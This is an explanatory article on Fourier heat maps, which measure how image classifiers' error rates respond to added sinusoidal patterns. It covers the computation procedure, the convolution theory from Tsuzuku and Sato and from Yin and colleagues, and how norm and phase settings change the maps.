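# Fourier heat maps: measuring how sensitive image classifiers are to each spatial frequency

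## What a Fourier heat map is and how it is computed

A Fourier heat map shows how often an image classifier errs when a regular striped pattern is added to its input. Each cell represents one pattern, with stripes ranging from broad to narrow and running at every angle the pixel grid allows. Researchers use these maps to compare networks that are about equally accurate on clean images but fail on different kinds of image corruption. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) drew the first ones in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* while looking for a way to attack classifiers. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) gave the method its present name and changed the procedure slightly in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*.

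### Classifiers, test sets and pixels

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which learn from labelled training images. Researchers measure a network's error rate as the share of images it labels wrongly in a test set, a separate collection of labelled images not used in training. Two commonly used datasets are CIFAR-10, which holds colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet, which holds photographs in a thousand classes that networks usually receive at 224 by 224 pixels.

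The network receives an image as an array of numbers, one per pixel for each of three colour channels (red, green and blue). Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Yin and colleagues use a scale from 0 (no light) to 1 (full brightness), so a change of 0.1 on their scale equals about 25 of the 255 steps. A perturbation is a second array of the same size that the experimenter adds to the image.

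### Spatial frequency and the Fourier transform

The Neuromatch Academy tutorial by Sunder, Maran and Leonov describes a sine wave with three numbers: its amplitude (how high the crests are), its frequency (how many cycles fit in a given length) and its phase (where the crests fall). In an image, the wave appears as stripes, and its spatial frequency is a pair of numbers (i, j), meaning i cycles from top to bottom and j from left to right. Frequency (0, 4) gives four vertical bars, (4, 0) gives four horizontal bars, and (4, 4) gives slanted stripes.

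A pixel grid limits how high a spatial frequency can be. The finest pattern across 32 pixels has 16 cycles, with bright and dark pixels alternating. A wave of 31 cycles sampled at 32 points has the same values as a wave of one cycle running the other way, so indices 31 and −1 refer to the same frequency.

The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform converts an image into a list of such waves. For one channel $x$ of size N × N, and with the sign convention of Tsuzuku and Sato, the entry for frequency (u, v) is

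$$\hat{x}[u,v] = \sum_{m,\,n} x[m,n]\; e^{-2\pi\sqrt{-1}\,(um+vn)/N}$$

where m and n count pixel rows and columns from 0 to N − 1, and u and v are the vertical and horizontal frequencies. The result is another N × N array, this time of complex numbers. The magnitude of each entry is the strength of one wave in the image, and its angle is the phase of that wave. Nothing gets lost on the way: an inverse transform adds the waves back together and returns the original pixels.

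The building blocks of the Fourier transform are complex exponentials, but pixel values must be real. With $\theta = 2\pi(im+jn)/N$, the block at frequency (i, j) equals $\cos\theta + \sqrt{-1}\,\sin\theta$, and the block at the mirror frequency (N−i, N−j) equals $\cos\theta - \sqrt{-1}\,\sin\theta$. Adding the two cancels the imaginary parts and leaves $2\cos\theta$. Tsuzuku and Sato prove the general rule that an array is real-valued if and only if each entry of its Fourier transform is the complex conjugate of the entry at the mirror frequency. Perturbing one frequency of a real image therefore requires perturbing its mirror as well.

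### The Fourier basis image

Yin and colleagues define the pattern for cell (i, j), which they write $U_{i,j}$, by three properties. It is real. Its transform has at most two non-zero entries, one at (i, j) and one at the mirror position. And its l2 norm, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries, is 1. Any array with these properties is a cosine:

$$U_{i,j}[m,n] = A\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(im+jn)}{N} + \varphi\right)$$

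The pair (i, j) determines the pattern's frequency and orientation. The pattern completes $\sqrt{i^2+j^2}$ cycles per image width along the direction in which the stripes change, and that direction makes an angle of $\arctan(i/j)$ with the horizontal. The phase is $\varphi$. The amplitude A is set by the requirement that the pattern have a norm of 1. A squared cosine averages one half over whole cycles, so the squared values of the N² pixels sum to $A^2N^2/2$, which equals 1 when $A = \sqrt{2}/N$.

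Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, define the pattern directly as a sine wave, without using the Fourier transform. The wave has a frequency f, a direction ω, an offset and a factor R that brings its l2 norm to 1. They describe its appearance on a photograph as a grating.

The definition doesn't fix the phase, which affects the finished map. Tsuzuku and Sato weight the two complex blocks by $1+\sqrt{-1}$ and $1-\sqrt{-1}$. This gives $2(\cos\theta - \sin\theta) = 2\sqrt{2}\cos(\theta + \pi/4)$, a cosine whose phase at the corner pixel is an eighth of a cycle. With this phase, the squared cosine averages one half for every pattern, including the few that are their own mirrors, for which most other phases give a different average. The same amplitude therefore works for the whole grid.

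The smallest useful example is a grid of 3 × 3 pixels. The documentation for MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *rai_toolbox.augmentations.fourier.generate_fourier_bases* shows every pattern for this grid. One pattern has the values 0.33, 0.12 and −0.46 from top to bottom in every column. These are the cosines of 45, 75 and 165 degrees multiplied by $\sqrt{2}/3 = 0.471$. The pattern's Fourier transform is zero everywhere except at the positions directly above and below the centre.

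### The procedure, step by step

The experimenter needs a trained classifier, a set of labelled test images and a perturbation norm v, which stays the same for the whole map.

1. Choose a cell (i, j) and build $U_{i,j}$.
2. For each test image X, draw a sign r, either +1 or −1 with equal chance, and form $X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$. For a colour image, do this in each channel independently.
3. Clip the result to the legal range: values above 1 become 1, and values below 0 become 0.
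4. Run the classifier on the perturbed image and compare its label with the true one.
5. Write the share of wrong labels into cell (i, j).
6. Go on to the next cell, until the grid is full.

As a single formula, with f for the classifier, $y^{(k)}$ for the true label of the k-th image and n for the number of images:

$$H[i,j] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[f\big(\mathrm{clip}(X^{(k)} + r_k\,v\,U_{i,j})\big) \neq y^{(k)}\right]$$

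The bold 1 stands for a function that equals 1 when the statement in its brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Flipping the sign swaps the pattern's crests and troughs, which shifts the stripes by half a cycle. Because the sign is random, each cell averages over two positions of the pattern. At frequency (0, 0), the pattern is a uniform tint, and the sign determines whether a channel gets brighter or darker.

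Sources treat the clipping step differently. Yin and colleagues report clipping for their experiments with data augmentation but leave it out of the heat-map formula. The instructions for their released code, *frequency analysis*, list the upper and lower clipping bounds and the random sign as optional. Tsuzuku and Sato always clip, and Vaish and colleagues clip when they add the patterns to training images. Clipping changes what the map measures, because cutting off a cosine's crests moves part of its strength to other frequencies and reduces its norm below v.

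### One cell with numbers

For example, in one channel of a CIFAR-10 image, the cell (3, 4) corresponds to a pattern with three cycles from top to bottom and four from left to right. Measured perpendicular to its crests, the pattern has five cycles per 32 pixels, so the crests are 6.4 pixels apart. Its norm is set to 4, the value Yin and colleagues used for this dataset.

The basis image has amplitude $\sqrt{2}/32 = 0.0442$. Multiplying it by 4 raises the amplitude to 0.177, or about 45 of the 255 brightness steps. The root-mean-square change per pixel is 4/32 = 0.125, or about 32 steps. A person would see the stripes immediately.

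With the phase set to zero, a crest falls on the top left pixel and a trough falls four pixels to the right, half a cycle later. If both pixels start at mid-grey (0.5), the sign r = +1 raises the first to 0.677 and lowers the second to 0.323, while r = −1 does the reverse. With r = +1, a pixel at 0.9 on a crest would rise to 1.077, but clipping limits it to 1, so it gains 0.1 instead of 0.177.

Suppose the classifier mislabels 620 of 1,000 images with this pattern added. The cell's value is then 0.62. This estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a gap of a point or two between two cells may be due to chance. Tsuzuku and Sato used a single randomly chosen minibatch per cell, and they note that the minibatch size controls the variance of the estimate. With 128 images, the batch size they used to train most of their networks, the standard error would be above 4 points.

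A pattern of a given norm has a smaller amplitude in a larger image. For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues set the norm to 15.7, nearly four times the CIFAR-10 value, but over 224 × 224 pixels this gives an amplitude of only $15.7\sqrt{2}/224 = 0.099$, about 25 brightness steps. In a colour image, if each of the three channels receives a pattern of norm 4, the total change has norm $4\sqrt{3} \approx 6.9$.

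### How many cells, and how much computing

A 32 × 32 map has 1,024 cells but only 514 distinct patterns, because cells (i, j) and (32−i, 32−j) represent the same stripes. Four cells pair with themselves: (0, 0), a uniform tint; (16, 0), alternating single rows; (0, 16), alternating single columns; and (16, 16), a checkerboard of single pixels. The other 1,020 cells form 510 pairs.

Yin and colleagues used 1,000 images per cell for CIFAR-10, so the map takes 514,000 classifications, and the other 510 cells are copies. Copying is exact only if both members of a pair use the same phase. A program that ignores the symmetry runs 1,024,000 classifications and produces two noisy estimates of most values. *FourierHeatmap*, an unofficial implementation in the Ecosyste.ms software index, produces a 31 × 31 map for CIFAR-10. A grid of that size covers frequencies from −15 to 15, omits the row and column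 at 16, and contains 481 distinct patterns.

Larger images require much more computation. A full 224 × 224 grid has 25,090 distinct patterns, and testing each one on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 1.25 billion classifications. Yin and colleagues show only the central 63 × 63 cells in their main ImageNet comparison. This smaller square has 1,985 distinct patterns, which still require about 99 million classifications per network.

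### How to read the finished map

Yin and colleagues place the lowest frequencies at the centre of the map, with the uniform tint in the central cell. Each horizontal step away from the centre adds one cycle across the image's width, and each vertical step adds one along its height. A cell's distance from the centre gives the overall frequency, and its direction from the centre matches the direction in which the stripes change. The stripes narrow to one pixel wide toward the edges of the map and approach the checkerboard toward the corners. Cells opposite each other across the centre are mirror pairs, so rotating the map by half a turn leaves it unchanged apart from sampling noise, and one half holds all the information.

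Yin and colleagues colour low error rates blue. A blue disc at the centre surrounded by warm colours, for example, means that the classifier tolerates gradual changes in brightness but fails on fine stripes.

Tsuzuku and Sato used the opposite layout. A raw Fourier transform puts frequency (0, 0) in the corner, and they kept that order, so the highest frequencies are at the centre of their maps. A bright spot at the centre therefore marks high frequencies in their maps but low frequencies in those by Yin and colleagues. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), which uses the definition with the unit norm and the random sign, states that it moves the low frequencies to the centre.

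The founding papers also record different quantities in the cells. Yin and colleagues use the error rate, while Tsuzuku and Sato use the fooling ratio, which is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the pattern is added, whether or not the original prediction was right. If a pattern has no effect, the fooling ratio is zero and the error rate equals its value on clean images, which was just under 4% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Yin and colleagues. This clean error rate is the natural baseline for an error-rate map, and the released code returns it with the map. The rise in the error rate can never exceed the fooling ratio, because an image cannot go from right to wrong without changing label. A change from one wrong label to another raises the fooling ratio but not the error rate. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so random guessing is wrong 90% of the time,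 and a cell near 0.9 means that the pattern has reduced the classifier's accuracy to about chance.

The pattern for every cell has the same norm, but most of the content of natural images lies at low frequencies, near the centre of the grid. So a pattern of norm 4 is a modest addition to what an image already has at low frequencies and a very large one at high frequencies. Yin and colleagues therefore use "high" and "low" as relative terms when they describe the frequency of a corruption.

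### Where the method came from

Tsuzuku and Sato came to the method through adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image designed to make a classifier fail. Earlier work had found universal perturbations, single patterns that change the prediction for a large share of images, often for several networks. Researchers built these patterns by iterative optimisation, but this revealed little about what the patterns had in common. Tsuzuku and Sato wanted to describe the directions in image space that the patterns shared, and the mathematics of convolution gave them a theoretical reason to suspect sinusoids.

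Their guess reduced what the attacker has to choose from 150,528 values, for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, to the two whole numbers that set the frequency of a sinusoid of fixed size. The attacker needs to see only the label that the classifier returns. The simplest way to find a good pair is to try every frequency on a batch of images and keep the one with the highest fooling ratio. A plot of all those ratios is a heat map. Tsuzuku and Sato presented the work in 2019 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference.

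Earlier experiments had shown that training a network on images with added Gaussian noise, or on adversarial perturbations, made it better at handling noise and many kinds of blur but worse at handling fog and reduced contrast. Yin and colleagues proposed that this was because the corruptions differ in frequency. Much of the strength of noise is in high frequencies (fine detail), while much of that of fog and contrast changes is in low frequencies (broad gradients). A heat map let them test this idea on each network one frequency at a time. They published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in the same year, and cite Tsuzuku and Sato's attack as concurrent work.

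## What theory predicts for linear classifiers and linear convolutional networks

For a linear classifier, the Fourier heat map can be calculated exactly from the weights and how close the test images are to the decision boundary. For a linear convolutional network, theory shows only that, of all perturbations of a given norm, a sinusoid disturbs the internal layers most. Tsuzuku and Sato based their attack on this result. Both results are proved for models much simpler than the networks researchers map in practice.

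### The exact map of a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. The weights form an image w of the same size as the input, and the score of an image x is

$$s(x) = \sum_{m,n} w[m,n]\,x[m,n] + b$$

where b is a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The absolute value of the score is the image's margin, the distance the score must move before the label changes.

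Adding the perturbation $r\,v\,U$ shifts the score by $r\,v\sum w\,U$, whatever the image. To evaluate the sum, let k = (i, j) be the frequency and let W be the unitary Fourier transform of the weight image:

$$W(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m,n} w[m,n]\,e^{-\sqrt{-1}\,\theta}, \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi(im+jn)}{N}$$

The factor 1/N makes the squared magnitudes of W add up to the squared weights. The pattern U is $\frac{\sqrt2}{N}\cos(\theta+\varphi)$, and this cosine is the real part of $e^{-\sqrt{-1}(\theta+\varphi)}$. The sum over pixels is therefore $\sqrt2$ times the real part of $e^{-\sqrt{-1}\varphi}\,W(k)$, and the shift in the score is

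$$\Delta = r\,v\,\sqrt{2}\;|W(k)|\,\cos\big(\varphi - \arg W(k)\big)$$

(A plus sign in the exponent of the transform gives $\varphi + \arg W$ instead.) The magnitude |W(k)| measures how strongly the weight image contains the wave. The cosine measures how well the crests of the pattern line up with the crests of that wave in the weights. If they are a quarter of a cycle apart, the pattern has no effect, however large |W(k)| is.

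An image changes label when the shift points towards the boundary and exceeds the margin. The random sign r points the shift the right way half the time, so without clipping the fooling ratio in cell k is

$$\tfrac12\,P\Big(\text{margin} < v\sqrt2\,|W(k)|\,\big|\cos(\varphi-\arg W(k))\big|\Big)$$

Suppose the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The weight image contains a strong wave with |W| = 1 and a weak wave with |W| = 0.25, at different frequencies. With the phases aligned and v = 1, the strong wave shifts the score by 1.41, which exceeds 71% of the margins and flips half of those images, or 35%. The other cases follow in the same way:

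| Norm v | Phase | Flips at the strong wave | Flips at the weak wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both aligned | 35% | 9% |
| 4 | both aligned | 50% | 35% |
| 1 | strong wave 80 degrees off | 6% | 9% |

In every row, the classifier is four times as sensitive to the strong wave as to the other. At v = 1 with aligned phases, the map shows that ratio correctly. At v = 4 it shows 50% for the strong wave and 35% for the other, because the strong wave's cell reached its 50% ceiling at v = 1.41 while the other kept rising. Above v = 5.66 both cells are at 50%. Shifting the strong wave's phase 80 degrees out of alignment reduces its effect to 17% of its full size, which reverses the order of the two cells. Averaging over all phases at v = 1 restores the ratio, with about 22.5% for the strong wave and 5.6% for the other.

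With more than two classes, a linear classifier keeps an image's label as long as that class's score stays the highest. Each pair of classes has its own weight image, the difference between the two classes' weights, so the heat map combines the spectra of several weight images.

By the same algebra, the most damaging perturbation of a fixed l2 norm is proportional to w, so its spectrum has the shape of |W|. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, compared adversarial perturbations with weights in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found correlations below 1, although linear theory predicts proportionality. They explain that an attack only has to switch the label, so it may use only some of the available directions. The choice of attack may also contribute, because their main attack limits the largest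 change to any single pixel. Under that limit, the best perturbation of a linear score has the same size at every pixel and copies only the signs of w.

### Why convolution singles out sinusoids

A linear classifier can have any weight image w, and it is most sensitive to changes in the direction of w, which is usually a mixture of many frequencies. Linearity alone therefore gives no reason to expect special sensitivity to sinusoids. Tsuzuku and Sato's argument for such sensitivity depends on convolution.

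A convolutional layer computes each output pixel from a small neighbourhood of the input, often 3 × 3 pixels. It uses the same weights, called the kernel K, at every position. At the border, the neighbourhood extends past the edge of the image, so the layer needs a rule for filling in the missing pixels. Tsuzuku and Sato assume wrap-around padding, which takes them from the opposite edge.

With a single input and output channel, such a layer multiplies the list of pixels by a matrix. For a row of three pixels and kernel weights a, b and c, the rows of the matrix are (a, b, c), (c, a, b) and (b, c, a). Each row is the one above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. This is called a circulant matrix. For a two-dimensional image, the matrix is doubly block circulant, meaning that it consists of circulant blocks arranged in the same cyclic pattern. For a 32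 × 32 image, it has 1,024 rows, and a 3 × 3 kernel fills nine entries in each.

The Fourier functions, the complex waves $e_k[m,n] = e^{2\pi\sqrt{-1}(im+jn)/N}$, pass through this matrix unchanged in shape. Moving a wave by p rows and q columns multiplies it by one fixed number, $e^{2\pi\sqrt{-1}(ip+jq)/N}$, and wrap-around padding makes this true at the border too. The layer adds up moved copies of its input, so

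$$\sum_{p,q}K[p,q]\,e_k[m+p,n+q] = \hat K(k)\,e_k[m,n], \qquad \hat K(k)=\sum_{p,q}K[p,q]\,e^{2\pi\sqrt{-1}(ip+jq)/N}$$

The Fourier functions diagonalise the matrix, so a cosine input produces a cosine of the same frequency, with its amplitude multiplied by |K̂(k)| and its phase shifted.

A kernel that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour multiplies the norm of a wave with j cycles across an image N pixels wide by 2 sin(πj/N). At 32 pixels, this factor is 0 for a uniform tint, 1.41 for eight cycles and 2 for sixteen, where the columns alternate. Changing a single pixel raises one output and lowers another by the same amount, which multiplies the norm by 1.41. Alternating columns with the same norm therefore change this layer's output more than any single-pixel change can.

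The singular value decomposition is the general tool for such comparisons. It finds a set of perpendicular input directions, called right singular vectors, that the layer turns into perpendicular outputs. Each vector has a singular value, the factor by which the layer stretches it, so the layer amplifies the vector with the largest value most. In *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) studied these values to limit how much each layer of a network amplifies its input. They proved that with one channel the singular values are the magnitudes |K̂(k)| of the kernel's Fourier coefficients.

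Real layers have many channels. *LFA applied to CNNs* (Van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl, 2025) gives a short derivation for this case. At each offset in the neighbourhood, the kernel holds a small matrix of weights, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. Multiplying these matrices by the factors above and adding them up gives one small matrix $P_k$ for each frequency. A convolutional layer is thus equivalent to taking the Fourier transform of every input channel, mixing the channels separately at each frequency, and transforming back to pixels. This is Tsuzuku and Sato's Proposition 1, whose proof follows Sedghi and colleagues.

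Proposition 2 extends this to a stack of layers with stride 1, which means that each layer computes an output at every pixel, and with no activation functions between them. The transform back at the end of one layer cancels the transform at the start of the next. At frequency k, a stack of d layers therefore acts as a single small matrix:

$$G_k = P_k^{(d)}\cdots P_k^{(2)}\,P_k^{(1)}$$

The stack of linear convolutional layers processes each frequency separately, so its right singular vectors can be chosen so that each is one Fourier function multiplied by a channel vector. For a colour image, the channel vector holds three complex numbers that set the strength and phase of the wave in red, green and blue. A heat map tests only a few channel vectors, because it gives every channel the same strength and at most a random sign. A cell can therefore understate the stack's greatest sensitivity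 at that cell's frequency.

The vectors in the proposition are complex, but the result also applies to real-valued patterns. A real kernel stretches a frequency and its mirror equally, so any combination of the two is also a singular vector, including a real cosine of any phase. Phase therefore does not affect how strongly a pattern disturbs the hidden layers of such a stack, although it can determine whether a linear classifier changes its label.

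Proposition 2 doesn't guarantee that the stack amplifies any frequency more than the others, or identify which one. A kernel that copies its input satisfies the proposition but amplifies every pattern equally, so a sinusoid disturbs its output no more than a single changed pixel does. Which frequencies stand out, if any, depends on the kernels that training produces. For linear networks with kernels as wide as the image, the theory that Ortega Caro and colleagues build on shows that training favors few frequencies.

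This algebra doesn't apply to fully connected networks, in which every unit has its own weight for every pixel. Their first weight matrix can have any singular vectors. Tsuzuku and Sato could therefore test the prediction that convolutional networks should have sensitive spots in their maps, while fully connected networks need not.

### Skip connections, normalisation and stride

Many networks contain skip connections, which add the input of a group of layers to its output. At frequency k, this replaces $G_k$ with $G_k$ plus the identity matrix. Frequencies still don't mix, so single Fourier functions remain singular vectors (Proposition 3), but the singular values can change a lot. For example, the subtraction kernel above computes each pixel's right neighbour minus the pixel itself. A skip connection adds the pixel back, which leaves only the right neighbour. The layer then shifts the image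 by one pixel and has a response of 1 at every frequency.

Proposition 4 deals with normalisation layers. During training, batch normalisation rescales each channel according to the images in the current batch. After training, it multiplies each channel by one fixed constant and adds another. The multiplication can be absorbed into the preceding kernel, and the added constant cancels in the difference between the clean and perturbed outputs.

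The one-frequency result does not hold for strided layers. A layer with stride s keeps only every s-th row and column of its output. On a 32-pixel image with stride 2, waves of 3 and 19 cycles take the same values at every second pixel, so they become indistinguishable in the layer's output. This effect is called aliasing. In two dimensions, the frequencies (3, 4), (19, 4), (3, 20) and (19, 20) all become the same frequency. Proposition 5 states that the right singular vectors of such a layer are mixtures of the s² frequencies that agree modulo N/s in both coordinates. Average pooling, which replaces each small block of pixels with its mean, is a strided convolution, so it behaves the same way.

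The conference version of Tsuzuku and Sato's paper prints the condition as "modulo s", which at stride 2 would group 3 with all other odd frequencies, not only with 19. The preprint has "modulo N/s", and its proof supports that form. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) independently derives that a stride of d couples frequencies L/d apart in a signal of length L. *Walrus* (2025), a paper on a neural network for simulating physical systems, also describes the output of a strided convolution as a sum of aliased frequencies after filtering.

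This matters for heat maps because they test frequencies one at a time. If a stride-2 layer responds equally to all four frequencies in a group, splitting a perturbation's norm equally among them can make their outputs add up. Each wave then has half the amplitude it would have alone, but the four together produce twice the output of any single wave. The groups also grow with each reduction. A network that halves a 224-pixel image five times, to 7 × 7, has 1,024 frequencies in every group. Tsuzuku and Sato's phrase "a combination of a few Fourier basis functions" therefore fits one strided layer much better than a deep network like this.

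### Why neighbouring cells should look alike

The propositions treat each frequency separately, so they alone would allow a map in which sensitive and insensitive cells are mixed at random. Tsuzuku and Sato, however, expected smooth maps because kernels are small.

In one experiment, convolutional layers with 3 × 3 kernels and 32 × 32 inputs were each trained to maximize their output for one Fourier function: (8, 8), (8, 16), (12, 12) or (16, 16). Each layer also responded strongly to Fourier functions with frequencies near its target.

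This follows from the formula for K̂(k). Yi (2020), in *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers*, writes a layer's response as a sum with one wave for each position in the kernel. For a 3 × 3 kernel, nine weights therefore determine the response at all 1,024 frequencies. None of the nine waves completes more than one cycle across the map in either direction, so their sum can't jump between adjacent cells.

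The target (16, 16), a checkerboard of single pixels, allows an exact calculation. Among single-channel kernels of a given norm, the one that responds most strongly is itself a 3 × 3 checkerboard of plus and minus signs. Its response at a frequency Δ cells away along one axis, relative to the peak, is

$$\frac{\big|1+2\cos(2\pi\Delta/32)\big|}{3}$$

The response is still 99% of its peak one cell away, 80% at four cells and 33% at eight, and it reaches zero between the tenth and eleventh cells. A kernel as wide as the image could instead respond to only a single frequency.

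Small kernels guarantee a smooth response in each layer but not in the network as a whole, because the responses of stacked single-channel layers multiply. Four cells from the peak, the response is 80% after one checkerboard layer and 11% after ten. One cell from the peak, it is still 88% after ten layers. Ten 3 × 3 layers cover a neighbourhood of 21 × 21 pixels, and sixteen cover more than a whole CIFAR-10 image.

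Tsuzuku and Sato had a practical interest in smoothness. If similar frequencies have similar effects, an attacker can use the results of a few queries to choose which frequencies to try next, instead of trying them all. Standard search methods such as Bayesian optimisation exploit this property.

### Where the argument stops

The assumption about padding is the easiest to defend. Most image classifiers pad the border with zeros, which makes the matrix Toeplitz instead of circulant. Each row is still a shifted copy of the one above, but entries shifted off one side no longer reappear on the other. Yi proved that the average difference between the singular values of the two matrices shrinks at least as fast as 1/n as the image width n grows. Van Betteray and colleagues compared the two numerically for layers with 16 input and 16 output channels. They found a clear difference on very small grids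 that faded as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 32 × 32.

A 3 × 3 kernel overlaps the padding at 12% of the positions on a 32 × 32 grid and at 75% on a 4 × 4 grid, so the approximation is worst in the late layers, where the grids are small. Both studies also concern singular values, but the argument for sinusoids depends on the singular vectors.

Activation functions are a more serious problem. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. For one image and a very small perturbation, this amounts to multiplying each position by one or zero, so the network is still linear in a small region around that image. But the ones and zeros depend on the image and vary across positions. Multiplying a wave by such a mask spreads it over many frequencies, so Proposition 2 no longer holds even for tiny perturbations. Heat maps use larger perturbations, and at a norm of 4 on CIFAR-10 these also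 change which units are above zero.

Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, has a similar effect. Tsuzuku and Sato acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover it. They suggest that it made two of their architectures more robust by mixing frequencies, but they didn't test this by removing the max-pooling layers. They also write that the theory's linear approximation may not hold well in deep networks, but that one can still expect Fourier patterns to disturb the hidden representations.

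A disturbed hidden representation need not mean a changed label, however. Yin and colleagues kept the two apart by drawing a second kind of map. For each frequency and layer, they averaged the norm of the difference between the layer's outputs for the clean and the perturbed image, and they placed these maps beside the error-rate map of the same network. In a linear stack this difference is the same for every image, so the hidden-layer map depends only on the kernels. The label depends on the final readout as well. With one channel and a linear readout c that has the unitary transform C, the whole network is a linear classifier with

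$$|W(k)| = |\hat K_1(k)|\cdots|\hat K_d(k)|\;|C(k)|$$

and the exact formula for its map applies. If C(k) is zero, the pattern can disturb every hidden layer and never move the score.

Many classifiers, including the Wide ResNet that Yin and colleagues mapped, average each channel over all positions before computing the class scores. Every wave except a uniform tint averages to zero. A linear network with stride 1, wrap-around padding and this kind of readout would therefore have a map of fooling ratios that is empty outside the central cell. With two stride-2 layers and a 32-pixel image, aliasing would add fifteen isolated cells, at frequencies that are multiples of eight, but measured maps look very different from either prediction.

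ReLU accounts for much of the difference. A cosine of amplitude A has a mean of zero, but after ReLU sets its negative values to zero, the mean is about A/π, or roughly a third of the amplitude. This change remains after the final averaging and can alter the class scores. ReLU's non-linearity therefore lets most single-frequency patterns affect the label, and it also invalidates the proof.

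## How norm, phase, colour and other settings change the map

Two Fourier heat maps of the same network can look quite different if experimenters choose different settings. Yin and colleagues' definition fixes each pattern's frequency and l2 norm but not its phase. Researchers also differ in how strong they make the patterns, how they treat the colour channels and what number they put in each cell.

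### Converting between norms

Yin and colleagues measure a pattern by its l2 norm. Tsuzuku and Sato use the l-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel. For a cosine on an N × N grid, an l2 norm of v per channel corresponds to a peak of

$$A = \frac{\sqrt2\,v}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{A\,N}{\sqrt2}$$

*Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis, 2022) tested the same networks at four l2 norms. The table lists converted values from all three papers, with peaks in brightness steps out of 255.

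| Images | Source | Peak | l2 norm per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Tsuzuku and Sato | 10 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Soklaski and colleagues | 11, 23, 34, 45 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Yin and colleagues | 45 | 4 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | Tsuzuku and Sato | 10, 20 | 6.2, 12.4 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | Yin and colleagues | 25, 39, 64 | 15.7, 24, 40 |

The main ImageNet maps in the two founding papers used patterns of similar strength (20 and 25 steps), but on CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues' patterns were 4.5 times as strong as Tsuzuku and Sato's.

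Conversion makes results from different papers comparable. On CIFAR-10, Tsuzuku and Sato's chosen pattern changed 82.3% of a Wide ResNet's labels at a norm of 0.89. In Soklaski and colleagues' tests, the most damaging pattern gave a Wide ResNet an error rate of 83% at a norm of 1. The two figures are close, although the first counts changed labels and the second counts errors.

The formula applies to one channel, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Many networks rescale the pixels before the first layer. If rescaling changes the range to between −1 and 1, a pattern of norm 4 added afterwards is equivalent to a pattern of norm 2 added before.

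Patterns with the same l2 norm can have different peaks, because a crest may fall between two pixels. For example, eight vertical bars across 32 pixels have a cycle four pixels wide. At norm 4 and phase zero, successive columns change by +45, 0, −45 and 0 steps. At a phase of 45 degrees, they change by +32, −32, −32 and +32. At that phase, 16 of the 1,024 cells have this lower peak, those whose coordinates are both multiples of eight. Scaling every pattern to the same peak would give these 16 patterns an l2 norm 1.4 times that of the others.

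A limit on the peak also allows patterns stronger than a sinusoid. If every pixel changes by the full peak, up or down according to the sign of the wave, the l2 norm rises by a factor of about 1.4 and the stripes have hard edges. Tsuzuku and Sato tried this on four ImageNet networks at peaks of 10 and 20 steps. The fooling ratio rose in six of the eight cases, most for GoogLeNet at 20 steps (from 62.3% to 74.1%), and fell by one or two points in the others. Because hard-edged stripes contain several frequencies, they are more useful for attacking a network than for mapping its sensitivity to each frequency.

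### Why strong patterns flatten the map

Soklaski and colleagues added each pattern to the whole test set. The table gives the mean error they reported over all patterns, in percent, with the error for the worst pattern in brackets. AugMix is a training method that mixes several randomly transformed copies of each image.

| l2 norm per channel | CIFAR-10, natural training | CIFAR-10, AugMix | CIFAR-100, natural training |
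|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 (83) | 12 (38) | 55 (92) |
| 2 | 46 (88) | 28 (83) | 74 (98) |
| 3 | 60 (90) | 42 (89) | 83 (99) |
| 4 | 68 (90) | 53 (90) | 88 (99) |

On clean images, the error rates of the three networks were 5.7%, 5.1% and 25.5%.

For the naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, the worst pattern at norm 1 already brings the error close to the 90% expected from random guessing. Increasing the norm can hardly raise the error in that cell, but it raises the error in the others, so the map loses contrast, as in the linear example. The gap between the worst pattern's error and the mean error shrinks from 59 percentage points at norm 1 to 22 at norm 4.

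The norm also affects comparisons between networks, and no single norm suits all three networks described here. At norm 1, the worst pattern does 45 points less damage to the AugMix network than to the naturally trained one. At norm 4, the worst-case damage is equal, although the means still differ by 15 points. Weak patterns, however, reveal little about a robust network. Soklaski and colleagues also trained a network on Fourier patterns, and its worst error at norm 1 was only 8%, so its map would be almost blank. At norm 4, its worst error was 44%.

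In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet tests, certain patterns raised the error rate above 70% at norm 15.7 and above 90% at norm 24. At norm 40, the error rate was at least 95% over a large area around the centre of their maps.

A mean over all cells mostly reflects fine patterns. In a 32 × 32 grid, only 197 of the 1,024 cells lie within eight cycles of the centre. Two networks can therefore have the same mean even if one is much worse at low frequencies.

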